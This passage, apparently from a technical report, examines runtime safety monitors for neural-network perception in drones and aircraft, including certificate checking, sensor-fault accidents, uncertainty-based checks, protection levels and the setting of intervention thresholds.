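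The results for simpler monitors fit this argument. In the driving simulator, Perception Simplex stopped for most obstacles in the neighbouring lane, and NASA's ground collision software gave excellent protection but raised frequent false alarms. Aviation designers can partly avoid this problem because ASTM lets them restrict a system to the conditions it covers. A monitor that is sensitive only in clear air is acceptable if the drone flies only in clear air, but this restriction doesn't help an operator who has to land in snow.

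Jackson and colleagues' solution uses the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The main controller, which may contain a neural network, has to justify each action with a "certificate". To continue straight ahead, the process runs as follows:

1. The lidar scans the road and digitally signs its readings.
2. The controller filters out the snow and selects readings that show a clear path.
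3. It sends the monitor the proposed action together with the selected readings.
4. The monitor checks that every reading lies beyond the car's stopping distance, that the readings span the whole lane, and that the gaps between them are small enough.

Each reading is physical evidence that the line from the lidar to the point of reflection is clear. If the readings cover the lane with small gaps, no obstacle wider and taller than those gaps can be closer than the stopping distance.

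The monitor uses data that the controller selected, but this is not circular, because the controller can leave readings out but cannot invent them. If it mistakes a fallen branch for snow and discards those readings, it leaves a hole in the coverage and the monitor rejects the certificate. At worst, a faulty controller fails to produce a good certificate, which stops the car unnecessarily. This meets Sha's condition for using a component without depending on it. The safety case still depends on the lidar. An applicant should also have the sensor sign the time of each scan, since an old scan with a valid signature could show a path that has since closed.

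Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale racing car, using confetti to simulate snow and plastic cables to simulate branches. The monitor accepted good certificates in the confetti and rejected those that left out the cables. The researchers proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an automated solver to check the safety argument for up to 100 lidar points.

The monitor has 32 lines of code and the controller has 2,162. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because 2,064 of the controller's lines belong to two general-purpose libraries and only 98 generate the certificate. But a monitor that filtered snow itself might need those libraries too, and the gap would be far larger if the controller used a neural network.

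The certificate proves only what the readings show. A paper bag and a falling rock of the same size leave the same hole in the readings, and a tall, very thin object may leave none. Jackson and colleagues also concede that rejecting an action because the controller failed to justify it is a bigger problem when the intervention is itself risky, as a go-around would be 200 metres from touchdown.

A certificate for a runway is harder to design. In *Certified Control*, an earlier version of the work, Chow, Richmond and colleagues include a camera certificate for lane markings and a variant that uses lidar to confirm that the supposed markings lie on the ground. A similar certificate could show that the image has straight edges where the network places the sides of the runway, but it could not establish the distance from the image alone.

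Jackson and colleagues suggest a variation that could solve this, in which the monitor uses the certificate to decide where to look with its own sensor. The drone's network might report that a radar reflector beside the runway should be straight ahead at 2,000 metres. In the haze example, the monitor would find no reflection at that distance because the reflector is at 2,300 metres. The drone would have to carry a radar, and every landing site would need a reflector.

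### A false runway that passes every plausibility check

All of these methods add hardware or ground equipment, so an applicant may hope to rely only on the range, rate and consistency checks that the input manager already performs. Suppose that the network mistakes a strip of tarmac beside the runway for the runway and, from the first image onwards, places the runway 40 metres to the left of its true position. The real runway is 30 metres wide, so the drone will touch down 25 metres beyond its left edge.

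With invented but reasonable limits, the checks give these results:

| Check | Limit | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways position is within range | 300 m | 40 m | Pass |
| Jump between images | 2 m | 0.1 m | Pass |
| Closing speed matches groundspeed | 3 m/s | 0.6 m/s difference | Pass |
| Corners imply the right runway width | 30 ± 3 m | 30.4 m | Pass |
| Runway direction matches the compass | 5° | 1° difference | Pass |
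| Position matches satellite navigation and survey | 20 m | 40 m difference | Fail |

Tightening the limits on changes would not help. If the true sideways position is p and the network reports p + c, where c is a constant error, the change between two images is

(p₂ + c) − (p₁ + c) = p₂ − p₁

The error cancels out, so a check on changes cannot detect it at any setting. The compass is independent of the network but cannot help here, because the strip of tarmac points the same way as the runway. Only the last check includes a measurement that a sideways shift would alter.

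A slow drift is somewhat easier to catch. If the network's estimate starts out correct but drifts left by half a metre per second, the drone follows it, and its inertial sensors record a sideways movement that does not appear in the network's output. A check that compares one second at a time will miss this, so the monitor has to add up the movement over the whole approach. The difference may by then be 40 metres, and the inertial sensors' own drift must be much smaller than that.

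### When the sensors themselves mislead the protection

Two Airbus accidents in 2008 show that several sensors and a sensible rule for combining them may not be enough. Both aircraft had stall protection that lowers the nose when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, becomes too large. Like a safety monitor with a recovery function, stall protection can override the pilot, and it relies entirely on its sensors.

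The accident near Learmonth that Littlewood and Rushby mention happened on 7 October 2008, when Qantas Flight 72, an A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending false spikes in many measurements, including angle of attack. To filter out such spikes, the flight control computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds whenever one unit's value jumped away from the others, then returned to live data. This worked well for single spikes. But when another spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers accepted it as genuine and pushed the nose down, although the aircraft was flying normally. This happened twice, injuring at least 110 passengers and nine crew members.

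Correct values were available from the other two units throughout. The weakness was in the timing of one filter. The Bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, so an applicant cannot expect flight testing to expose such a fault. Tests of the checks in the drone's input manager should therefore use repeated faults at awkward intervals, including the exact length of every timer in the code.

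XL Airways Germany Flight 888T crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, on 27 November 2008, killing all seven people on board. The A320 was on a test flight at the end of its lease. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that ground staff had rinsed the aircraft with water three days earlier without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of the three sensors and froze during the flight, fixing both at almost the same value. Because these two agreed, they outvoted the third, which was working. The crew then slowed the aircraft at low altitude to demonstrate the stall protection, but the protection did not activate and the aircraft stalled.

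The frozen values would have passed a range check, because they were normal for cruising flight, and a rate check, because they did not change. Voting works when sensors fail separately, but here it made matters worse because one wash had disabled two of them in the same way. Comparing the readings with a different kind of measurement, such as airspeed, could have helped. In level flight the angle of attack has to rise as an aircraft slows, but these two readings stayed constant while the airspeed fell.

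A drone with three cameras and three copies of its network could fail like the A320, because haze would make all three copies estimate the same wrong distance and a vote would accept it. If the drone also had an independent source, it could fail like the A330 when a brief fault in that source triggered a go-around close to the ground. The applicant therefore has to assess what happens when the independent source is wrong and the network is right.

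### What is left for the network to do

If satellite navigation is good enough to judge the network, the drone could perhaps land by satellite navigation and leave the network on the ground. An authority may well raise this objection, and it applies to every method here. The usual reply is that checking can need less precision, less range or less understanding than performing the task:

| Separate source | What it can check | What still needs the complex function |
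|---|---|---|
| Navigation and terrain data | Whether a pull-up would still clear the ground | Deciding where to fly |
| Simple lidar detector | Whether something solid is close ahead | Recognising it, and planning a way round it |
| Active surveillance | Whether a broadcast range is roughly right | Locating the other aircraft precisely |
| Certificate checker | Whether the selected readings show a clear path | Finding those readings among the snow |

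The reply is convincing for ground collision avoidance, because a terrain database cannot fly a mission. For a runway detector, the monitor and the network estimate the same quantity, so whether the reply holds depends on the numbers.

Let n be the network's largest ordinary error, m the largest error of the separate source, and L the largest network error that the drone can safely tolerate at a given point. The two position estimates may differ by as much as n + m when nothing is wrong, so the alarm limit has to be at least that large. When the network's error reaches L, the estimates may differ by as little as L − m, so the limit can be no larger than that. Both conditions can hold only if

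n + 2m ≤ L

An aircraft can land using the separate source alone if m is no larger than P, the precision that the landing needs. The network is therefore both useful and checkable by the monitor only when m is larger than P but no larger than (L − n) ÷ 2.

The separate source can be less precise than the landing requires only while the drone still has room to correct a mistake. Suppose that the drone has to touch down within 5 metres of the centreline, that the network's ordinary sideways error is 4 metres, and that satellite navigation may be wrong by 12 metres. At 500 metres from touchdown, the drone can still correct a sideways error of 40 metres or go around. The sum n + 2m is 28 metres, below the 40-metre limit, so satellite navigation can check the network there even though it is too imprecise for the landing itself. At touchdown, the tolerable error might be only 12 metres, and the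 separate source would need to be accurate to within 4 metres. Since the landing requires only 5, a source that accurate could land the drone without the network.

Operators often want a camera for landing because satellite signals can fail or be jammed. If the monitor relies on satellite navigation, jamming disables the monitor just when the network is most useful, and ASTM's coverage rule then forbids using the network. An operator who wants the camera as a backup for satellite navigation has to give the monitor a source that works without satellite signals, such as the radar and reflectors.

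## Monitors that read the network's own uncertainty or internal state

If the drone has no radar and cannot rely on satellite signals, its monitor can use only the camera image and the network. The monitor can test whether the image resembles the training images, or use an error estimate that the network produces with its answer. It can also test whether several points in the answer are consistent with each other, or read values inside the network.

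### Early monitors for taxiing aircraft

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, lists four things a monitor can check: the network's inputs, its internal state, its outputs and the state of the whole system. These slides from the avionics company Collins Aerospace treat the network as the complex function of F3269-17. In the demonstration, a network estimated an aircraft's distance from a runway or taxiway centreline. The team deliberately trained it badly, using only morning images. When they ran it at four in the afternoon, the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

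Three monitors calculated the distance from the centreline using satellite navigation, a classical vision algorithm and inertial sensors. A selector chose whichever had the highest confidence, and the system could slow or halt the aircraft. A fourth monitor tested whether the camera image was typical of the training data. According to the slides, it is used only to let the aircraft recover from a temporary slowdown or halt. But *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, describes the monitor as able to stop the aircraft and quotes its designers as calling it "not a trusted component".

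A false alarm from a monitor that can only stop the aircraft delays the flight, but a monitor that lifts a restriction can return control to a network that is still wrong. An applicant who copies the design in the slides should require confirmation from a trusted monitor before the aircraft speeds up again.

The three position monitors are also not fully independent. The satellite monitor adds up velocity over time, so it needs a starting position, and the vision algorithm can reset that position. The inertial monitor starts from whichever of the other two estimates is better. If the vision algorithm followed the wrong painted line, its error could spread to all three.

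He and Schumann built a monitor for a similar network trained on images taken at nine in the morning. After two in the afternoon, the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway and the network effectively stopped working. Their monitor has 28 rules. Some set limits on the image's brightness, fuzziness and obstruction, and others check that the network's outputs don't jump about or freeze. One rule flags an aircraft that stays near the right-hand edge while pointing further right, but it takes both position and heading from the network, so a steady error could go undetected.

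The soundest rule for the shadow problem is a clock check that permits operation only between 9:00 and 14:30, because shadows don't affect a clock. The 14:30 limit looks half an hour too late, since performance drops after 14:00.

A monitor can sometimes get a formal guarantee from the network's outputs alone. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, the aircraft starts from a known position, and each network estimate leads to a known steering command. With a model of how the aircraft moves, the monitor can compute the aircraft's path without assuming that the estimates are right. It intervenes when the next command could take the aircraft off the taxiway. The starting position and the motion model are, in effect, the independent evidence.

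That model is coarse. In its simplest version, the taxiway has three strips and a turn moves the aircraft exactly one strip sideways. The study also used error rates from 11,108 images to calculate the probability that the monitor would intervene during a run. This probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The drone could use the same approach, starting from its last good satellite position, but wind and sensor drift would soon make the calculated position unreliable.

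### Images unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input differs from the training data. Comparing whole images is impractical because a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. Detectors therefore reduce the image to a few quantities, such as brightness and contrast. Some use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images, and treat an image as unfamiliar if the autoencoder rebuilds it badly.

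Cima and colleagues explain that an image with abnormal brightness is abnormal, but an image with normal brightness may still be unlike anything in the training set.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tests a simple detector on runway images. Before flight, the designers calculate the brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges in every training image. They fit a curve to the values of each quantity and mark the extremes, such as the most unusual 1 per cent. In flight, the monitor rejects an image if any of the four quantities is extreme.

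The study compares this detector with two other monitors. An operating-domain monitor uses position and attitude to check that the aircraft is inside a defined landing cone. A feature monitor uses values from a layer near the network's output. Its designers record these values for correct detections, sort them into groups and draw a box around each group. The monitor rejects an answer whose values fall outside all the boxes.

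The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were absent from the training data. In this table, the last column is calculated from the study's results, and the others are percentages of all images:

| Monitor | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers missed | Correct answers rejected | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
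| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Using all three monitors cut the number of missed errors by almost half. But the system also rejected 41 per cent of images, and the answers it accepted were wrong nearly as often as before. The image-statistics monitor did little better than chance on these images. About 21 per cent of the answers it rejected were wrong, compared with 20 per cent for random rejection.

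The study concludes that availability is too low for safety-critical use. The error rate among accepted answers seems a bigger problem for certification credit, because the aircraft would act on those answers. The study used simple monitors to illustrate its categories, and more sophisticated ones may well do better.

A second test added fog, blur, noise and brightness changes to the images. In the heaviest fog, the image-statistics monitor caught 96 per cent of the network's errors, but only by rejecting 95 per cent of all images. In the lightest fog, it missed 63 per cent of the errors. The drone's problem is like the second case, because light haze misleads its network without changing the image much.

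The feature monitor did worst when the network was wrong most often. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images, and the feature monitor caught errors on only 4.7 per cent. The noise had corrupted the values the monitor read.

### An error estimate from the network

A network can also predict how large its own error is likely to be. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to locate the four corners of a runway and to give a standard deviation, σ, for each coordinate. The training penalty for one coordinate has the form

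penalty = e² ÷ 2σ² + ln σ

where e is the actual error. With an error of 2 pixels, a σ of 0.5 gives a penalty of 7.3, a σ of 2 gives 1.2, and a σ of 8 gives 2.1. The penalty is lowest when σ matches the error, so training discourages both overconfidence and excessive caution.

They used 10,093 training images and 1,261 validation images from LARD, a public set of runway pictures. The mean error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the design, and a typical σ was about 1 pixel in the version they examined further. The predictions were well calibrated, meaning errors fell within the predicted ranges about as often as they should. The predictions were still slightly overconfident, and the paper suggests widening each σ by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use.

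Those results may overstate performance at a new airfield. The researchers chose the validation images at random, so pictures of the same runway could appear in both the training and validation sets. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* avoided this by splitting its training data by runway, because pictures of one runway are so alike that a random split leaks information.

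The network learns σ from the same images as its answer, so σ is meaningful only on images like those. More careful testing would not remove this limit. Valentin and colleagues warn that the network may be both badly wrong and highly confident in unfamiliar conditions, so they use σ as an input to another check instead of relying on it alone.

### Checking that the corners fit together

That check comes from satellite navigation. A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can test whether their signals agree on one position, a technique called Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM). Runway corners offer a similar surplus. Four corners give eight pixel coordinates, while the camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation, has only six unknowns. The adapted check has five steps:

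1. The network predicts the four corners and a σ for each coordinate.
2. A solver finds the camera pose that best fits them, giving less weight to coordinates with a large σ.
3. The software calculates where the runway's surveyed corners would appear from that pose.
4. It subtracts these positions from the predicted ones, divides each difference by its σ, then squares the results and adds them up.
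5. It rejects the answer if the total is above a threshold.

If the errors follow the predicted normal distributions, the total has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each spare coordinate. A threshold of 13.8 would then cause a false alarm on about 1 image in 1,000.

The 2025 study tested this with one kind of fault, in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The researchers created the fault artificially across the validation images. The totals were clearly separate from those of normal images, because no camera position fits two correct near corners and two badly misplaced far ones.

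If an error moves all four corners in a coordinated way, however, a wrong camera pose may explain it perfectly. In the haze example, the drone is 2,300 metres from the runway and 105 metres up, but the network's output corresponds to a distance of 2,000 metres. With a runway 30 metres wide and 1 kilometre long, and a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, each corner has to move only about two pixels to produce this error. The solver would attribute the remaining difference to a pitch error of 0.3 degrees. The total in step 4 would then be close to zero, so no threshold would help detect the error.

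Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their check gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it may be unable to detect the fault at all if the correlation is perfect. Haze could cause correlated errors because it affects the whole runway, whereas a stray shadow might displace one corner.

The network can also weaken the check by reporting a larger σ. If it doubles every σ, the total falls to a quarter, and an inconsistent answer may pass. Widening each σ by 20 per cent, as the paper suggests, also weakens the check, dividing the total by 1.44. A designer should therefore use test data to set an upper limit on σ and reject any answer whose σ exceeds it.

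### Checking features inside the network

The 2026 interpretability study by Valentin and colleagues examines a different network, a vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches and represents each patch as a long list of numbers. These numbers are hard to interpret directly, so the study describes each patch as a combination of at most eight patterns, or "atoms", from a learned dictionary of 512.

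The researchers then separate content from style by comparing their four image sources. They classify an atom as content if it appears about equally often in all four sources, and as style if it is concentrated in one or two. Content atoms often correspond to something like a runway edge or threshold marking, while a style atom might correspond to a colour palette. The network's final layer placed 82 per cent of its weight on content atoms.

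The share of weight placed on content did not distinguish the better network from the worse one. A second version of the network, trained from scratch, placed 80 per cent of its weight on content, which was not meaningfully different from the first version's share, but its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first.

The monitor finds which atoms are active in the parts of the image that the network used, adds up their scores and accepts the network's answer if the total is high enough. No atom can lower the total. When no atoms are recognised, the monitor is biased towards rejection, which is sensible because an answer should not be trusted if the network found nothing familiar in the image.

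With only 34 of the 512 atoms, the monitor achieved an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen acceptable image scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one 96 per cent of the time. The unacceptable images were crops with all four runway corners out of frame, so the test measured whether the monitor could tell that the runway was missing. It gives little evidence of whether the monitor could spot a visible runway in the wrong place. The researchers also used images from the test set to build the dictionary, so the score might be lower on new images.

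In light haze, the runway's edges and markings may still be visible and their atoms would still be active, so the monitor could accept a distance that is wrong by 300 metres. According to the study, if all four image sources share a feature, such as clear skies, the method will also misclassify it as content.

### Why credit is hard to earn

All these monitors use the same camera as the network, most also share its training images, and the feature monitors read values that the network computed. A single cause, such as haze, can therefore make both the network and its monitor fail.

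A second obstacle is that the safety monitor must also be assured. An engineer can develop the arithmetic of the corner check to level A because it is ordinary code with clear requirements, but the σ values it uses come from the network. The atoms, the boxes around feature values and the limits on image statistics also come from data. Correct code does not make these learned parts trustworthy. An applicant would need evidence for them at the monitor's assurance level, and producing that evidence is much the same problem as assuring the network.

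Cima and colleagues take the stricter view that the network and its out-of-distribution detector are one unit that needs a high assurance level, and that an RTA architecture cannot reduce that level, though they leave room for future work on credit from RTA. They also argue that once a monitor becomes complex enough, it is better to put the complexity into the monitored system. This argument is persuasive for a monitor that is itself a large network, but much weaker for a corner check that needs only some linear algebra and a threshold.

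An unassured detector can still be useful alongside an assured monitor if, like the network's own output, it can only add alarms. The designer would have to disable it in the last 300 metres, where the go-around no longer works. The applicant could not count such a detector towards coverage under F3269, because nobody has shown that it detects the relevant misbehaviour.

### What an error bound can support

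The best case for credit rests on a bound for the error. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) adapt another part of RAIM to calculate one in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*. The error should stay below this bound, called the protection level, with a stated probability, even if the corner check has missed a fault. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, which is the largest safe error, the system declares the network unavailable.

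For each direction, such as distance to the runway, the protection level is

PL = g × λ + k × s

The first term covers a missed fault. The calculation uses the fault that causes the most distance error for the trace it leaves in the corner check. The slope g is that error in metres per unit of trace, and λ is the largest trace that the check could still miss with an acceptable probability. The second term covers ordinary noise, where s is the standard deviation of the estimated distance and k depends on the allowed risk.

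At 500 metres from the runway, with the camera from the haze example and a σ of 1 pixel, s is about 12 metres. With invented values of 5 for k, 8 metres for g and 8 for λ, the protection level is λg + ks = 64 + 60 = 124 metres. The network is available because this is below about 150 metres, the largest error that keeps the drone within 8 metres of its glide path. At 1,000 metres, s is about 46 metres and the noise term ks alone is 230 metres, so the network is unavailable unless it is more precise or the drone has a longer lens.

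This calculation also fixes a weakness in the corner check. Overestimating σ can let a network pass the corner check when it should fail, but it also raises the protection level and makes the network's output unavailable. The remaining danger is that σ is too small and the corners are mutually consistent.

The bound assumes that ordinary errors follow the predicted normal distributions and that the estimated pose is close enough to the true one for a linear approximation to work. Most importantly, the designer must limit which faults are possible. Otherwise the protection level is infinite, because some combinations of corner errors cannot be detected.

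With four corners and an unknown orientation, the method can cover a fault in only one corner. If separate instruments supply the orientation, it can cover faults in two. Predicting more points, such as threshold markings, would let the method cover more faults, but would not help when one cause shifts every point together.

Bruvik and colleagues assume that corners fail independently, each with the same probability p. They note that nobody has measured such probabilities for neural networks, whereas satellite faults have been monitored for a long time. Under their assumption, the chance that at least two of four corners fail is about 6p². If the total risk allowed is 1 in 10 million per image, p has to be below about 1 in 7,700 just to keep these uncovered faults within that limit. If haze instead shifts all four corners on 1 approach in 500, the uncovered risk on an average approach is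 20,000 times the limit.

Conformal prediction does not assume that errors are normally distributed. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) apply it to the box that a detector draws around a runway. They note that the detector's own confidence score provides no statistical guarantee. Their method measures the detector's errors on calibration images kept separate from training and enlarges the box accordingly.

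To keep to a 4 per cent risk that the true runway extends beyond the enlarged box, the designer allows a 1 per cent risk on each of the four sides. With 1,000 calibration images, the margin for each side is the 991st smallest error on that side. The method works with any detector, but for a risk of 1 in 10 million per side, the designer would need about 10 million calibration images to get a finite margin.

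The guarantee also assumes that calibration images and flight images are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same mixture of conditions. Successive frames of one approach are nearly identical, so thousands of frames may contain little more information than one. The guarantee is also only an average, so if 1 approach in 500 is hazy, a detector could fail on every hazy image and still meet a 4 per cent target, since haze would contribute only 0.2 per cent.

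The enlarged box is a region of the image, so it does not directly bound the error in distance. Bruvik and colleagues cite work that converts conformal regions for individual points into bounds on the camera's pose, but note that those bounds are not linked to specific faults or an alert limit.

An applicant could still make a limited claim. For the drone, it might cover approaches to surveyed runways within 500 metres of touchdown, in daylight and good visibility. It would state that, under those conditions, the distance error stays below 150 metres unless the monitor withdraws the answer, with a stated residual risk and no more than one faulty corner. Assured components would have to check the conditions without using the network. A clock can check for daylight, and an instrument at the landing site could measure visibility to rule out approaches in haze.

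These restrictions deal with haze by keeping the drone out of it. The applicant still needs evidence that unanticipated causes rarely shift all four corners together in clear weather. For example, on a clear day that meets every condition in the claim, the network could place all four corners on the strip of tarmac beside the runway, and the corner check would find a good fit.

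## Setting the trigger threshold and the recovery

Even a monitor with good evidence can act too late. The aircraft keeps moving while the monitor detects a problem and the recovery takes effect. The designer therefore starts from the predefined bounds, which the aircraft must never cross, and works backwards to the trigger threshold. Taxiing is the simplest example, because the recovery is to brake to a stop.

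### The taxiing calculation

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) analyses a network that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline. It treats exceeding the allowed sideways offset as the hazard, and leaving the side of the runway as the accident that may follow. The offset runs from the centreline to the aircraft's long axis, so the wheels on one side reach the edge before the axis does. On a taxiway 30 metres wide, an aircraft whose main wheels sit 3 metres either side of that axis would leave the pavement at an offset of 12 metres. A bound of 10 metres leaves a 2-metre margin.

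In this illustrative case, the aircraft taxies at 8 m/s and may point up to 10 degrees away from the centreline when the network goes wrong. Detection and switching take 0.5 seconds, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 2 m/s every second. The designer then works through four steps:

1. During detection and switching the aircraft rolls 4 metres, which takes it 4 × sin 10° ≈ 0.7 metres sideways.
2. Braking from 8 m/s takes another 8² ÷ (2 × 2) = 16 metres, or about 2.8 metres sideways.
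3. Subtracting both from the bound leaves 10 − 0.7 − 2.8 = 6.5 metres. The aircraft's true offset must not exceed this when the monitor trips.
4. The monitor's separate position source may be wrong by 1.5 metres, so the threshold is 6.5 − 1.5 = 5.0 metres.

In general,

T = B − (vt + v² ÷ 2a) × sin θ − ε

where T is the threshold, B the bound, v the speed, t the time for detection and switching, a the braking, θ the heading error and ε the largest error in the monitor's own measurement. In the worst case, the monitor reads 5.0 metres when the aircraft is really at 6.5, and the aircraft stops exactly on the bound.

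If the monitor takes its position from the network, ε is the network's largest error. An error of up to 6.5 metres uses up all the remaining room and reduces the threshold to zero, so the monitor would have to stop an aircraft that appears to be exactly on the centreline. If nobody can put a limit on the network's error, the designer cannot compute a threshold.

If the network's largest possible error were only 4 metres, a threshold of 2.5 metres would be valid even with no other position source. But the whole safety case would then depend on that limit, which would need evidence at the monitor's assurance level. An average error from testing would not be enough, because the formula uses the largest error.

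The other terms matter too. Here each row changes one value and keeps the separate position source:

| Change | Sideways drift | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 m | 5.0 m |
| Speed of 4 m/s | 1.0 m | 7.5 m |
| Speed of 12 m/s | 7.3 m | 1.2 m |
| Heading error of 20° | 6.8 m | 1.7 m |
| Detection and switching in 1.5 s | 4.9 m | 3.6 m |
| Wet surface, braking at 1 m/s² | 6.3 m | 2.2 m |
| Icy surface, braking at 0.5 m/s² | 11.8 m | None |

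Speed has the largest effect because stopping distance grows with its square.

### Thresholds that change with the situation

A fixed threshold must be set for the highest permitted speed and the worst heading. A dynamic threshold uses the current values, so an aircraft taxiing at 4 m/s may stray 7.5 metres before the monitor stops it, but every value in the formula then needs an assured source. Wheel sensors can supply the speed, and a compass compared with the surveyed direction of the taxiway can supply the heading.

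Centreline networks usually estimate heading as well as position, but using that heading to set the threshold can be unsafe even when the monitor's position source works perfectly. If the network estimates a heading error of zero when the true figure is 10 degrees, the formula gives a threshold of 8.5 metres. The aircraft could already be 10 metres off the centreline when the monitor trips, and it would stop at 13.5 metres, off the pavement.

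Cofer's taxiing demonstration uses a predicted stopping position in a similar way. The monitor issues one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitor time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

In the example, if the monitor orders the aircraft to slow to 4 m/s when it is 3.5 metres off the centreline, the aircraft drifts to about 6.3 metres while it slows. That is beyond the threshold for 8 m/s but within the 7.5-metre threshold for 4 m/s, so the aircraft need not stop.

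### False alarms

The monitor's position source can be wrong in either direction, so an aircraft that is actually 3.5 metres off the centreline may give a reading of 5.0 metres and trip the monitor. To avoid such false alarms, the network and the steering must keep the aircraft within 3.5 metres of the centreline in ordinary operation. Reducing the position source's error by a metre allows the threshold to be a metre higher and also makes the readings less likely to exceed it by mistake.

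Designers often require several high readings in a row before the monitor acts. Torens and colleagues point to SAE's ARP6539, a recommended practice for developing flight control monitors, which covers nuisance trips and the time needed to confirm a fault. If a monitor takes ten readings a second and noise pushes 1 in 1,000 of them over the threshold, it would raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds. Requiring three high readings in a row would cut this to about one in three years of continuous taxiing. The monitor would then act 0.2 seconds later, so the threshold would have to be 0.3 metres lower.

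An improvement that large requires the errors in successive readings to be independent. Satellite navigation errors change slowly, so three readings taken within 0.2 seconds share most of their error, and the benefit would be far smaller.

Long confirmation times are dangerous. He and Schumann tolerate short violations of their centreline rules to avoid too many false alarms. One rule lets an aircraft near the right-hand edge point further right for up to 10 seconds. At 8 m/s and 10 degrees, the aircraft in the example would move 14 metres sideways in that time. Their aircraft taxies slowly and may have a much smaller heading error, so 10 seconds could suit their system, but another designer would need to repeat the calculation before using it. Their monitor also reads its signals only once a second, which could add another 1.4 metres of sideways movement in the example.

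How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the consequences of the recovery. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot expected pilots to switch off the F-16's ground collision avoidance system after a single false pull-up. In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and start an aggressive recovery when they were no longer comfortable, to find out when an intervention would feel justified. The resulting rule counts an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it starts more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when it could still clear the ground.

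An unnecessary stop on a runway may block another aircraft that is about to land. For an aircraft with nobody on board, the applicant needs to set a limit on such stops based on that risk rather than on annoyance to a pilot.

### Repeated switching

If the monitor returned control as soon as the reading fell below 5.0 metres, an aircraft near the threshold might brake and accelerate several times a minute. Hobbs and colleagues call such a system unlatched. A latched system, such as the F-16's, stays in recovery until a separate release condition is met.

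For the taxiing aircraft, the release point should be well inside the threshold. With an error of 1.5 metres either way, readings can change by 3 metres while the aircraft stands still, so a release point of 2.0 metres or less would prevent noise alone from switching control one way and then back. He and Schumann add a rule that limits how often control may alternate between the same two functions.

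ASTM requires the monitor to support a return from the recovery function to the complex function (SM-006), although returning control is only a goal. It also requires the designer to prevent harmful transients when control switches between functions (RTAS-004). A network's output can look normal in haze, so before returning control the monitor needs either a fresh comparison with its separate source or confirmation that the haze has gone.

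### Blending instead of switching

The F-16 flights that Singletary and colleagues published in 2026 took place between 9 and 20 September 2024. To blend the pilot's commands with the backup manoeuvre, their safety filter calculates

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

where λ = e^(−βh) while the aircraft is inside the safe region. The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. The software simulates it continuously, and h measures how much room would remain at its tightest point. The constant β sets how early the filter intervenes. With β = 1, the backup has a 5 per cent share of the command at h = 3, 37 per cent at h = 1 and full control at h = 0.

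In one of the 14 tests, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the filter prevented both. In others, the load on the aircraft briefly went outside its limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g. The designers had allowed commanded loads right up to those limits, and the aircraft's response overshot the commands.

Those overshoots did no harm in the tests, but a designer who had declared 4 g a predefined bound would have had to report a failure of the RTA system. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the commanded limit, which in effect sets a threshold inside the bound.

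Blending did not entirely eliminate repeated switching. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, λ fluctuated and the aircraft bobbed gently. The filter also began to intervene rather far from the floor.

The filter received its state data from the aircraft's own systems through a Lockheed Martin module, and none of it came from a perception network. The flights are good evidence that a filter can restrain an unassured pilot when it has reliable measurements of altitude, position and load, but they did not test what happens when those measurements come from a perception network whose reliability is in question. If the position were wrong, h would be wrong too, and the filter might leave λ near zero.

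Blending is also hard to fit into F3269 as written. The switch may pass on only one function's output, and a blended command comes from two. An applicant could call the blend a recovery function, but the rule on assured data would then bar the blend from using the pilot's or network's command.

### Recovering without perception

Because unassured data is banned, the recovery function can use only what the aircraft can measure without the network. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives a useful test for whether those measurements are enough. It defines a recovery set as a group of states in which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely using only the remaining measurements. A stationary aircraft on an empty taxiway is in such a set because it only needs to keep its brakes on.

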